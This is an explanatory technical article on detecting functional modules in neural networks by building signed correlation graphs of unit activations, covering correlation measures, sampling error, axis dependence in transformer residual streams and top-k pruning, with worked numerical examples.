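# Finding functional modules in neural networks with signed correlation graphs and community detection

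## What it means to look for modules among neurons

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with many small parts. Training adjusts its numbers until it can do something useful, such as name the object in a photograph or predict the next word of a text, but leaves no record of which parts do what. Researchers can investigate this with a method borrowed from brain imaging. They feed the network many inputs, record how strongly each part reacts to each input, draw a graph that joins the parts whose reactions rise and fall together, and look for clumps, called communities. Each community is a candidate *functional module*, a group of parts that together perform an identifiable job. A graph that also records which parts have reactions that move in opposite directions is a *signed correlation graph*.

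### Units, graphs and communities

A *unit* is one channel of the network that carries a single number, called its *activation*, for a given input. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers using *weights*, the numbers that training sets. In the simplest networks, a unit is an artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a non-linear function.

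Transformers, the networks behind current language models, require the broader term "unit" rather than "neuron". A transformer passes a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, from layer to layer, and each block adds its output to that vector: h(next) = h + f(h), where h is the vector and f is the block's computation. Each coordinate of the vector has an activation, as a neuron does, but no separate component produces it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, therefore call these coordinates units and describe them as "bookkeeping channels of a shared workspace".

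Suppose a layer has five units and the network sees four photographs, with these activations:

| Unit | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each row is one unit's *activation vector*. The correlation between two rows is a number from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when the rows rise and fall together, close to −1 when one rises as the other falls, and close to 0 when neither pattern holds. A and B correlate at 0.97, and C and D correlate at 0.92. A and B each correlate negatively with both C and D, with values between −0.82 and −0.97. E's correlations with the other units are all between −0.25 and 0.25.

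We can turn this into a *graph* by drawing a dot (a *node*) for each unit and a line (an *edge*) between each pair, with the correlation as its *edge weight*. Once we remove the weak edges to E, the graph has two *communities*, A with B and C with D, with positive edges inside them and negative edges between them.

We can't conclude that these are an animal module and a vehicle module. Four photographs are far too few, and even four thousand would not settle it, because the graph records only that A and B vary together on these inputs. They might react to fur, or to the grass behind most animals in the dataset.

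### Three senses of "module"

A *structural module* is a set of units joined by strong weights. In principle, finding one requires only the trained network and no data. Fernando and Guitchounts cite 2021 work by Filan and colleagues, who found that the weight graphs of trained networks fall into clusters more readily than those of untrained ones. Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, also start from the weights. They group neurons in the same layer that have similar strong connections to the adjacent layers. When they switched off one such group in the first layer of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, accuracy on the digit 3 fell by 32.57%.

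A *correlation community* is a set of units that vary together over some dataset. The communities may change with the dataset, even though the weights stay the same. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Network*, count this as an advantage over a graph of the wiring, which joins only neurons in adjacent layers and cannot be used to explain why the same network does well on some data and badly on other data. A correlation graph can join any two neurons and depends on what the network is processing.

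A *functional module* is a set of units that do a job together. Correlations alone cannot show that a set of units is a functional module. The most direct test is *ablation*, which means removing the units, or setting them to zero, and checking whether the network fails at that job but can still do other things.

Correlation can be high between units that don't work together and negative between units that do. Suppose one early unit feeds both A and B, but the later layers use only A. A and B will correlate almost perfectly, even though B contributes nothing. Or suppose one unit is active only for cats and another only for dogs, and the next layer adds the two to detect an animal. These units work together but are never active at the same time. If each has activation 1 for its own animal and 0 otherwise, their correlation over the four photographs is −0.33.

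Neuroscientists use a similar set of terms, but their "functional" can mislead because it means roughly "correlated". Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define *functional connectivity* as statistical dependence between two neural systems, whatever its cause, and *effective connectivity* as the influence that one system exerts on another. A third term, anatomical connectivity, refers to the physical wiring. Machine-learning researchers adopted the word "functional" along with the method, so a paper about the "functional network" of a model is usually about correlation structure, which may or may not do anything in the model.

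### Why look beyond single neurons

Studying neurons one at a time is simpler, and it has taught researchers a good deal, including that removing certain single neurons badly damages a language model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, argue that this approach misses how neurons work together, because one neuron can take part in several functions and its role depends on which others it works with. They support this mostly with findings from neuroscience. *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cites some evidence from artificial networks, where earlier work tried to match features between networks and found the codes spread mainly across many neurons.

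Modules could also make a network practical to inspect. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, has 4,096 coordinates at every layer, which form more than eight million pairs. Nobody can inspect that many pairs by hand, but a few dozen groups per layer would be manageable if the groups meant something.

But the argument from shared neurons also counts against sorting neurons into separate modules. If one neuron serves several functions, an algorithm that puts each neuron in exactly one community, as most standard algorithms do, must misplace some neurons.

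### The five steps

Studies differ in nearly every detail, but the full procedure runs as follows.

1. Record activations. Run a dataset through the network and store every unit's activation on every sample.
2. Correlate. Compute the correlation between the activation vectors of each pair of units.
3. Prune. Keep the stronger correlations as edges and drop the rest, since a graph in which everything touches everything is slow to process and hard to read.
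4. Detect communities. Run an algorithm that groups nodes whose mutual links are stronger than some stated standard.
5. Test. Check that the groups are not what chance would produce, then find out whether their members do a job together, for instance by ablation.

The first four steps will usually return some grouping whatever the data, noise included. Few of the early studies got far with the fifth.

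### From brain scans to language models

The correlation step comes from neuroscience. Friston and colleagues trace the effort to infer influence from simultaneous recordings back to electrode work by Gerstein and Perkel in 1969. The better-known starting point for correlation networks is a 1995 experiment by Biswal and colleagues using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* describes how they took 512 images of a resting brain over about two minutes, one every 250 milliseconds. They used an earlier finger-tapping study to choose a spot in the motor cortex, then correlated its signal with the signal everywhere else. The signals in other regions involved in movement rose and fell with it, although the person was at rest.

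Many of Biswal's colleagues suspected that the result was an artefact. One senior investigator blamed it on letting graduate students design experiments, according to *Brain network mapping and glioma pathophysiology*. Biswal later ruled out blood vessels, head movement and breathing as the main causes, and opinion shifted. The same concern applies to artificial networks, where a shared input or a quirk of the dataset can make two units correlate, just as breathing can make two brain regions correlate.

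*Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis* (Horta and Mileo, 2019) proposed an early version for image classifiers. *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) developed it into something close to the five steps. The 2021 paper used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, and kept only edges above 0.3, which discarded every negative correlation. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this left 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, about 2.3% of the possible pairs. The ten output classes were also nodes, so the researchers could see which community each class belonged to. Deer, dog and horse were in one community; frog, bird and cat were in another; and the four vehicle classes were in a third. Ten runs of the algorithm gave the same result.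 Horta and colleagues also removed neurons, but they chose them by how central they were in the graph, so this did not test the communities themselves.

In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) studied how groups of neurons develop during training. They trained image classifiers with only fully connected layers and dropout, saved each one at twenty points, and built a graph for each hidden layer at each point. For each image class, they took the 50 neurons with the highest average activation and computed, for each pair, the share of the class's images on which both neurons exceeded their own average for that class. The weight of an edge is the sum of these shares over all classes, so it is not a correlation in the usual sense. For example, if two neurons both exceeded their averages on 600 out of 1,000 images of the digit 7, that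 class added 0.6 to the weight of their edge.

Mostafa and Mondal treated the neurons representing each class as a community and scored these communities with *modularity*, which compares the number of edges inside communities with the number expected in a random graph. They correlated that score with training accuracy across the twenty points. The two mostly rose together. Using the version of modularity that allows for edge weights and overlapping communities, the correlation was 0.77 in the second layer of a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.88 in the fourth layer of one trained on images of plants, but 0.02 in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

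They also trained networks on randomised labels, where there is nothing real to learn, but those results are hard to interpret. The correlation was −0.63 in the first layer and 0.48 in the second for digits, and 0.43 and 0.26 for pictures of clothing. Those networks reached only 11% to 12% training accuracy on ten classes, so there was very little accuracy for modularity to correlate with.

Class-related groups seem to have sharpened during training in several small networks. In the first layer of the MNIST network, for example, the number of neurons that represented only the digit 0 rose from 20 to 30. The larger correlations between modularity and accuracy are weaker evidence than they appear, because almost anything that drifts steadily during training will correlate with accuracy over twenty snapshots. The graph also has some class structure built in from the start, since each class contributes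 edges only among its own 50 neurons.

Zhang and colleagues switched to ordinary (Pearson) correlation and put all hidden neurons of a network into one graph. They dropped the signs of the correlations, used the strongest ones to link every neuron into a single tree, and then added the next strongest edges until the graph reached a chosen density, such as 2.5% of all pairs. The graphs were "small-world", meaning that a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, yet any two nodes are only a few steps apart. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 scored between 3 and 5 on the usual small-world index, where anything above 1 qualifies.

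Zhang and colleagues also found more of this local clustering in networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches neurons off during training. They read it as a sign of more "functional groups", whose neurons encode similar features, but this goes further than their data because they did not check what any particular group encoded. Correlation graphs also cluster partly for mathematical reasons. If A correlates with B at 0.9 and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. Random graphs have no such constraint, which makes the small-world result less surprising, though it does not explain the difference that dropout made.

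Any pruning rule involves an arbitrary cut-off. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, avoided one by keeping every correlation, again without its sign. (They note that brain research has no accepted standard on whether to keep signs.) They gradually raised a threshold and recorded how the graph lost its loops and broke into pieces. For each dataset, they trained 80 networks, 20 under each of four training regimes, and used a clustering method to sort them by regime from these records alone. The average purity of the resulting clusters, where 1 means perfect sorting, was between 0.78 and 0.88. Purity was lower, at 0.46 to 0.57, when they sorted graphs by the class of image the network was processing, but still above the 0.1 they give for random grouping. The shape of the whole graph evidently carries information about how a network was trained and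 which class of image it is processing, but it does not identify any particular set of neurons as a module.

Since 2025 the work has shifted towards language models. *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models* (Monnier Weil, Horta and colleagues, 2025) extended the co-activation graph to transformers. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built a separate Pearson graph for each piece of text, using the successive tokens (words or word fragments) as samples. A simple predictor could estimate from the graph alone how well the model had predicted that text. It explained 85% to 91% of the variation in three small models, compared with about 40% for predictors that used the activations. The comparison may favour the graph, because in the smallest Pythia model the graph has about 590,000 numbers per text, while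 a layer has only 768 neurons. However, the graph still predicted better than the activations with 99% of its edges removed.

Liu and colleagues used independent component analysis, an fMRI technique that tries to separate recorded signals into the hidden sources that were mixed to produce them. They found that masking key networks containing less than 2% of the neurons could seriously impair a model. *FNF* (2026) finds networks in a similar way and uses them as a fingerprint to decide whether two language models belong to the same family. Neither study builds a correlation graph. Fernando and Guitchounts built one from the residual streams of three language models, kept the signs of the correlations, and ran community detection on it.

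## Measuring correlation between two units

Units A and B, which respond mainly to the cat and dog photographs, correlate at 0.97. That number is a *Pearson correlation*, the measure behind most graphs of this kind. If two units have activations a and b on the same N samples, with averages ā and b̄, their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

where each sum runs over the samples. A sample raises r when both units are above their averages or both are below, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

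The same quantity has a simpler form. To *z-score* a unit, subtract its average from each activation and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the activations spread. The correlation is then the average product of the two units' z-scores:

r = (1/N) Σ z(A) × z(B)

Unit A's activations are 4, 5, 1 and 0, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.06. Unit B's are 3, 5, 0 and 0, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.12.

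| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score of A | 0.73 | 1.21 | −0.73 | −1.21 |
| z-score of B | 0.47 | 1.41 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Product | 0.34 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 1.14 |

The average of the four products is 0.97.

Because z-scoring removes each unit's average and scale, r stays the same if we add a constant to a unit's activations or multiply them by a positive number. Multiplying them by a negative number flips the sign of r. Fernando and Guitchounts list z-scoring as a separate step before the Pearson correlation, but this doesn't change r. A unit with the same activation on every sample has to be left out of the graph because its standard deviation is zero, which makes its correlations undefined.

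### What counts as a sample

The formula works for any list of samples, but the meaning of the correlation depends on what the samples are. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reviews how this varies between fields. A sample is a moment in time in most brain imaging, a respondent in a questionnaire study, and usually a person or animal in genetics.

For image classifiers, the natural sample is an image. A unit in a fully connected layer produces one activation per image, but a channel in a convolutional layer applies one filter at every position and so produces a map of activations. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) summed the absolute values in each map to get one number. Two channels that react to opposite corners of the same photographs can then correlate strongly. Hod and colleagues also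 recorded activations before the ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero, because they expected the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is absent. For convolutional channels, taking absolute values discards much of that information, since a map full of −5s gets the same total as a map full of 5s.

A language model produces a new set of activations at every token, so there are more options for which activations to correlate. Fernando and Guitchounts used only the last token of each of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. In the models they studied, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole passage. Their correlations therefore describe the model when it has processed the full passage and is about to predict the next token. But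 encyclopedia paragraphs usually end with a full stop, so many of the 1,000 samples are probably the same token in different contexts, and the correlations might miss units that vary together on verbs, for example.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, treated every token as a sample and used 100 million of them. They correlated neurons in the *MLP* blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which pass each token's vector through a layer of ordinary neurons, across five models trained from different random starting points. They found that 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. When every token is included, two units can correlate because both react to a local feature such as a comma, rather than to a property of the whole passage.

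A compromise is to average over the tokens in each sentence, which smooths out differences between words but keeps differences between sentences. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) does this for 627 sentences.

A different question lies behind the single-text graphs of Zheng and colleagues, who built about 10,000 of them per model from texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Correlation across texts reflects how texts differ, for instance in topic or style. Correlation within a text reflects how its tokens differ from one another. The two can even have opposite signs. Suppose two units have these activations on two three-token texts:

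| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Unit Q | 3, 2, 1 | 13, 12, 11 |

The correlation between P and Q is −1 within each text but 0.95 across all six tokens, because both units are much more active on the second text. A graph built from the pooled tokens would join P and Q with a strong positive edge, while a graph built from any one text would join them with a negative edge. Both kinds of graph are valid, but their communities may differ.

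### Sampling error

Two unrelated units will still show some correlation in a finite dataset. If the N samples are independent, these chance correlations centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. For N = 1,000 that is 0.032, so about 95% of unrelated pairs have correlations between −0.062 and 0.062.

In a layer with 4,096 independent units, about 420,000 pairs would fall outside that range, and the strongest correlation would probably be around 0.17. A pruning rule that keeps each unit's strongest edges regardless of their size would therefore keep edges that reflect only sampling noise. With 100 million independent samples, the error would be 0.0001.

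Samples are rarely independent. If a dataset of 1,000 texts consists of 250 texts that each appear four times, the repeats add no information, and the error is 1/√250, or 0.063. Neighbouring samples that are similar but not identical add some information, but less than independent samples would. If both units' activations correlate with their own previous values at φ, and this correlation decays geometrically with distance, a standard approximation for the effective number of samples is N(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²). With φ = 0.8 and 1,000 samples, the effective number is about 220, and the error rises from 0.032 to 0.067.

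Dependence between samples is a particular problem for graphs built from a single text, because successive tokens share most of their context. Correlations measured over 256 tokens would have an error of 0.063 even if the tokens were independent. Fernando and Guitchounts used separate passages, but they took them in dataset order, and neighbouring passages in WikiText-2 often come from the same article. Two units that both respond to military history could therefore be highly active together for thirty samples in a row, which would be closer to one independent observation than to thirty. Drawing each passage from a different article would reduce this problem, but shuffling the same 1,000 passages would not.

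De Varda and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they compared language models with brain scans. Their sentences came in short passages, each on one topic, so they held out whole passages for testing so that no passage had sentences in both the training and test data.

### Nonlinear dependence and extreme samples

Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two units. Suppose one unit takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and another always equals its square (4, 1, 0, 1 and 4). The first unit determines the second, yet their correlation is zero because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. A case like this could arise if one unit is positive for praise and negative for criticism while another responds to strong opinions of either kind.

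Extreme samples can make unrelated units appear correlated. If two unrelated units each have a standard deviation of 1 over 999 samples, adding one sample on which both reach 50 raises their correlation from about zero to about 0.71.

Language models do produce extreme samples like this. De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models, the first token, and the last token when it was punctuation or a special marker, had activation vectors orders of magnitude longer than those of other tokens. They excluded these tokens, which had inflated their results. A design that uses only last tokens can't simply exclude them. If every last token were equally extreme, the distortion would be small, but a mixture of ordinary and extreme ones could create large correlations throughout a layer. Z-scoring does not prevent this, because an extreme sample is still extreme after rescaling.

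### Other measures of dependence

Several alternatives fix one of these problems, usually at a price.

| Measure | What it detects | Signed? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Linear dependence | Yes | A few extreme samples can dominate |
| Spearman correlation | Any steadily rising or falling relation | Yes | Ignores the size of differences |
| Covariance | Linear dependence, weighted by how much the units vary | Yes | Highly variable units dominate |
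| Partial correlation | Linear dependence that other units do not account for | Yes | Hard to estimate with many units |
| Mutual information | Any dependence | No | Hard to estimate from limited data |

*Spearman correlation* is the Pearson formula applied to rankings. In the example with one extreme sample, that sample becomes the highest-ranked of 1,000 and contributes only about 0.003 to the correlation. Hod and colleagues chose Spearman because networks are nonlinear and they saw no reason to expect linear relations between arbitrary neurons. They then squared the correlation, which removes the sign. For the squared unit, the Spearman correlation is still zero because the relation falls and then rises.

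*Covariance* is the average product of the two units' deviations from their means, without the division by their standard deviations. Multiplying B's activations by 10 multiplies its covariance with A by 10 and leaves their correlation at 0.97. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used both measures, taking the absolute value of each. They noted that earlier work had argued for covariance because the directions in which activations vary most affect learning and match differences that people perceive. They also had two reasons to prefer correlation: they did not want a few highly variable units to skew a measure of a whole layer, and their clustering algorithm had mostly been developed for graphs without edge weights.

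*Partial correlation* is the correlation that remains between two units after accounting for others. If A and B each correlate with C at 0.8, and with each other at 0.64, their partial correlation given C is zero, because C accounts for all of their shared variation. This would help remove correlations that come from a common cause, such as Masuda and colleagues' example of two genes that both respond to temperature and therefore correlate across people from different climates. But it would also remove the edge between two units that respond to the same feature because both receive it from a third unit, and someone looking for modules may want to keep those two together.

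Partial correlation is also hard to compute at this scale. Zhang and colleagues rejected it because their networks had too many neurons for good estimates. The standard calculation accounts for all the other units at once, which requires inverting the correlation matrix. With 1,000 samples and 4,096 units, this is impossible without further assumptions, such as that most partial correlations are zero.

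*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, and is zero only when the two are independent. It is 1.52 bits for the unit and its square when the five values are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues chose not to use it because estimates from real data are inaccurate. Mutual information also has no sign, so it can't produce a signed graph by itself.

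Zhang and colleagues chose Pearson correlation because it takes little computation, has a fixed range and is easy to interpret. Songdechakraiwut and Wu give much the same reasons, and add that brain researchers commonly use it and that it detects synchrony well. These reasons are mostly about convenience and do not show that dependence between artificial neurons is linear. A study could check this with little extra computation by recomputing its communities with Spearman correlation.

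### Correlations depend on the choice of axes

All of these measures share a more basic problem, because correlations between units depend on which directions in activation space we choose as units.

Take two units, x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1, that correlate at 0.8. Now describe the same activations with two new numbers:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. It loses no information, since we can recover x as (u + v)/√2 and y as (u − v)/√2. But u and v have zero correlation. Their variances are 1.8 and 0.2, while x and y each had a variance of 1, so the correlation between x and y has become a difference in variance between u and v.

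The same trick works for a whole layer. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If we subtract the averages and use these *principal axes* as coordinates, any two coordinates that vary have zero correlation. The graph then has no edges and therefore no communities, although the activations contain the same information as before.

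This matters in practice because the network largely doesn't depend on the residual stream's original axes. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's outputs. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises why. A block computes F(x) = W(out) σ(W(in) x), where σ is its nonlinear part. If a rotation Q turns x into Qx, replacing W(in) with W(in)Qᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, cancels the rotation, so σ receives the same input as before. Replacing W(out) with QW(out) then rotates the block's output to match the rotated stream.

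Between blocks, a transformer also rescales the residual stream. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its length (up to a constant), and rotation does not change that length. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

They used the result to compress models by rotating each block's activations onto axes very close to the principal axes, then deleting the directions with the least variation. The rotated coordinates may not be exactly uncorrelated, because they did not subtract the averages first. So a language model whose residual stream has a correlation graph with almost no edges can produce the same text as one whose graph has many.

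MLP neurons are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become √2 and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so we can't rotate the neurons without changing what the network computes. *AERO* (2024) makes the same contrast between layers with an elementwise nonlinearity, which breaks their rotational symmetry, and layers without one, whose representations can rotate freely. Researchers call a set of axes singled out in this way a *privileged basis*.

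The objection is therefore much weaker against graphs of neurons in image classifiers than against graphs of residual-stream coordinates, such as Fernando and Guitchounts's. It also applies to the graphs of Zheng and colleagues, who call their units neurons but correlate the coordinates of the model's hidden states.

### Do trained residual streams favour some axes?

The rotation argument shows that a transformer doesn't need special residual axes, but there is good evidence that training makes some axes special anyway.

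Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated reports that a few residual coordinates in large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model they trained with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers. For a more general test, they used *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

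Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing the part of LayerNorm that depends on the axes made no difference. Rotating the finished model barely affected its performance, which confirms the theory and suggests that numerical rounding isn't the cause. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

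Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes, it stayed near zero, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the heavy tails, at least in a small model. But a few dozen outlier coordinates can produce heavy tails, so we can infer little from them about the other thousand or so.

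De Varda and colleagues tested all the coordinates in 12 models from six families. They matched each unit in one model to its most strongly correlated unit in another, measured the correlation of each pair on new sentences, and then repeated this after rotating the axes at random. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones, and the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. The original axes also matched individual points in human brain scans better than random ones did (0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another). However, the best rotation they found did much better than the original axes, so they call the original axes "partially canonical".

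Most of the advantage came from training. In pairs of Pythia models trained from different random seeds, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 after training.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses mathematical arguments to reach a different conclusion: privileged axes exist in the MLP and attention branches of a transformer but not in the residual stream. The two results are fairly close, because De Varda and colleagues found only a weak preference in the residual stream. They suggest that a residual coordinate may inherit some of its behaviour from the few MLP neurons that contribute most to it, with Adam encouraging this by scaling each output weight separately. The weak preference would then be a by-product of a stronger one in the MLP.

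A correlation graph of residual coordinates is therefore not entirely arbitrary, but much of it might look similar with randomly chosen axes. Random axes can also have sizeable correlations. If a layer's activations vary equally in 40 directions and hardly at all in the rest, two random axes will typically have a correlation of about 1/√40, or 0.16, positive or negative. That is five times the sampling error for 1,000 samples, and collecting more data will not reduce it.

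To test whether the communities depend on the neuron axes, one can rotate the activations at random, rebuild the graph and see whether the communities are weaker. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies a similar control to single neurons. It counts a neuron as universal only if its correlation with a neuron in another model is more than 0.5 higher than its correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer. Fernando and Guitchounts use an untrained network as their baseline, which shows what training adds but not whether the result depends on the axes.

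## Turning the correlation matrix into a sparse graph

A layer of 4,096 units has 8,386,560 pairwise correlations, and hardly any are exactly zero, so a graph built from the full matrix connects almost every unit to every other. Most studies prune this graph before they look for communities.

One reason to make the graph sparse is to save computing resources, although how much this matters depends on scale. One layer's matrix takes about 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry, which a laptop can easily hold. But Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, and a single matrix for all of them would take about 840 gigabytes.

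Many weak correlations can also add up to more than a few strong ones. Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.3 with each of 20 related units, while its correlations with the other 4,075 units are sampling noise. With 1,000 samples, the noise correlations have an average absolute value of about 0.025, so their absolute values total about 103, compared with 6 for the related units. Much of this noise would cancel if we kept the signs, but taking absolute values prevents that.

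There is also a statistical argument for pruning. Masuda and colleagues describe simulations in which the true covariance matrix was sparse, and setting the small entries of the estimated matrix to zero brought it closer to the true one. But a residual stream whose activations vary mostly in a few dozen directions would have real correlations between most pairs of units, so pruning would discard information along with noise.

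### Top-k pruning

*Top-k pruning* keeps the k strongest correlations of each unit:

1. Compute the correlation matrix and set its diagonal to zero, because otherwise every unit's strongest partner would be itself.
2. For each unit, rank the other units by the absolute value of their correlation with it, and list the first k.
3. Make a new matrix that has the original correlation, with its sign, wherever the column's unit is on the row's list, and zero everywhere else.
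4. Make the new matrix symmetric, since one unit can be on another's list without the reverse being true.

Fernando and Guitchounts use k = 20 for all their models, which makes the graphs denser for models with fewer residual coordinates. Gemma 4 E4B has 2,560 coordinates instead of 4,096, so the same k keeps a share of its pairs about 1.6 times as large.

This method is closely related to the *k-nearest-neighbour graph*, long studied in machine learning, which joins each data point to the k points closest to it. The two methods coincide when all the correlations are positive. If we scale each unit's z-scored activation vector to length 1, the distance between two vectors is √(2 − 2r), so the closest vectors are the most positively correlated. The methods differ when correlations are negative. For example, two units with r = −0.9 are 1.95 apart, near the maximum distance of 2, but top-k pruning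 ranks the pair as strongly connected.

### Edges on only one list

Step 4 needs a *symmetrisation* rule for edges that are on only one of the two units' lists. The either-unit rule keeps them, the both-units rule drops them, and averaging keeps them at half weight. Fernando and Guitchounts keep whichever of the two entries has the larger absolute value. For a one-sided edge, one entry is the correlation and the other is zero, so this is the same as the either-unit rule.

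For 4,096 units and k = 20, the rules have these effects:

| Rule | Edges | Share of pairs | Edges per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit | 40,960 to 81,920 | 0.49% to 0.98% | At least 20 |
| Both units | At most 40,960 | At most 0.49% | 0 to 20 |
| Average | Same as either unit | Same as either unit | At least 20, some at half weight |

The ranges follow from the total number of list entries, which is 4,096 × 20 = 81,920. An edge on both lists accounts for two entries and a one-sided edge accounts for one, so the edge counts under the either-unit and both-units rules always add up to 81,920. If every edge is on both lists, each rule keeps 40,960 edges.

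The two rules differ most for hubs and antihubs. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for nearest-neighbour graphs, defines *hubs* as points that are unusually often among other points' nearest neighbours, and *antihubs* as points that never are. Both become more common as the number of dimensions grows. A unit that is on 500 other units' lists has between 500 and 520 edges under the either-unit rule and at most 20 under the both-units rule. An antihub has exactly 20 edges under the either-unit rule and none under the both-units rule, so under the latter it belongs to no community.

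Researchers disagree about which rule is better for clustering. *Clustering with UMAP* (2021) uses the both-units rule because two-sided edges are a stronger sign of similarity and because the rule limits hubs by capping each unit at k edges. *HDLouvain* (2026), which groups mass-spectrometry readings, uses the either-unit rule because its small, tight clusters often have one-sided edges to hubs, and dropping those edges would fragment the clusters. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) describes the both-units graph as well suited to clusters of different densities, but still recommends the ordinary k-nearest-neighbour graph as a first choice.

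*Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (Maier, Hein and von Luxburg, 2009) defines clusters as dense regions of a distribution and derives bounds, for each rule, on the probability that the graph's connected pieces match them. The bounds are similar for the two rules when the aim is to find all the clusters, but the both-units rule is better for finding only the clearest one. Its success then depends only on that cluster, whereas success under the either-unit rule depends on the least distinct cluster in the data.

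More surprisingly, they show that the best k grows in proportion to the number of points n, although a k of the order of log n is enough to hold a cluster together. For 4,096 units, log n is about 8, and k = 20 is only 0.5% of n. Their proofs assume independent points, ordinary distances and unweighted edges, so they don't give the best k for a correlation graph. But the result suggests that a k just large enough to keep the graph connected may be too small.

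### A seven-unit example

Suppose seven units have these correlations:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.32 |
| a2 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.30 |
| a3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.28 |
| b1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| b2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | −0.10 |
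| b3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | −0.08 |
| g | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.08 | – |

The a units form one group, the b units form another, and g leans weakly towards the a units. With k = 2, each a unit lists the other two a units, each b unit lists the other two b units, and g lists a1 and a2. With k = 5, each a or b unit lists all the others except g, and g lists all the others except b3.

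| k | Rule | Positive edges | Negative edges | Edges to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either unit | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Both units | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Either unit | 9 | 11 | 5 |
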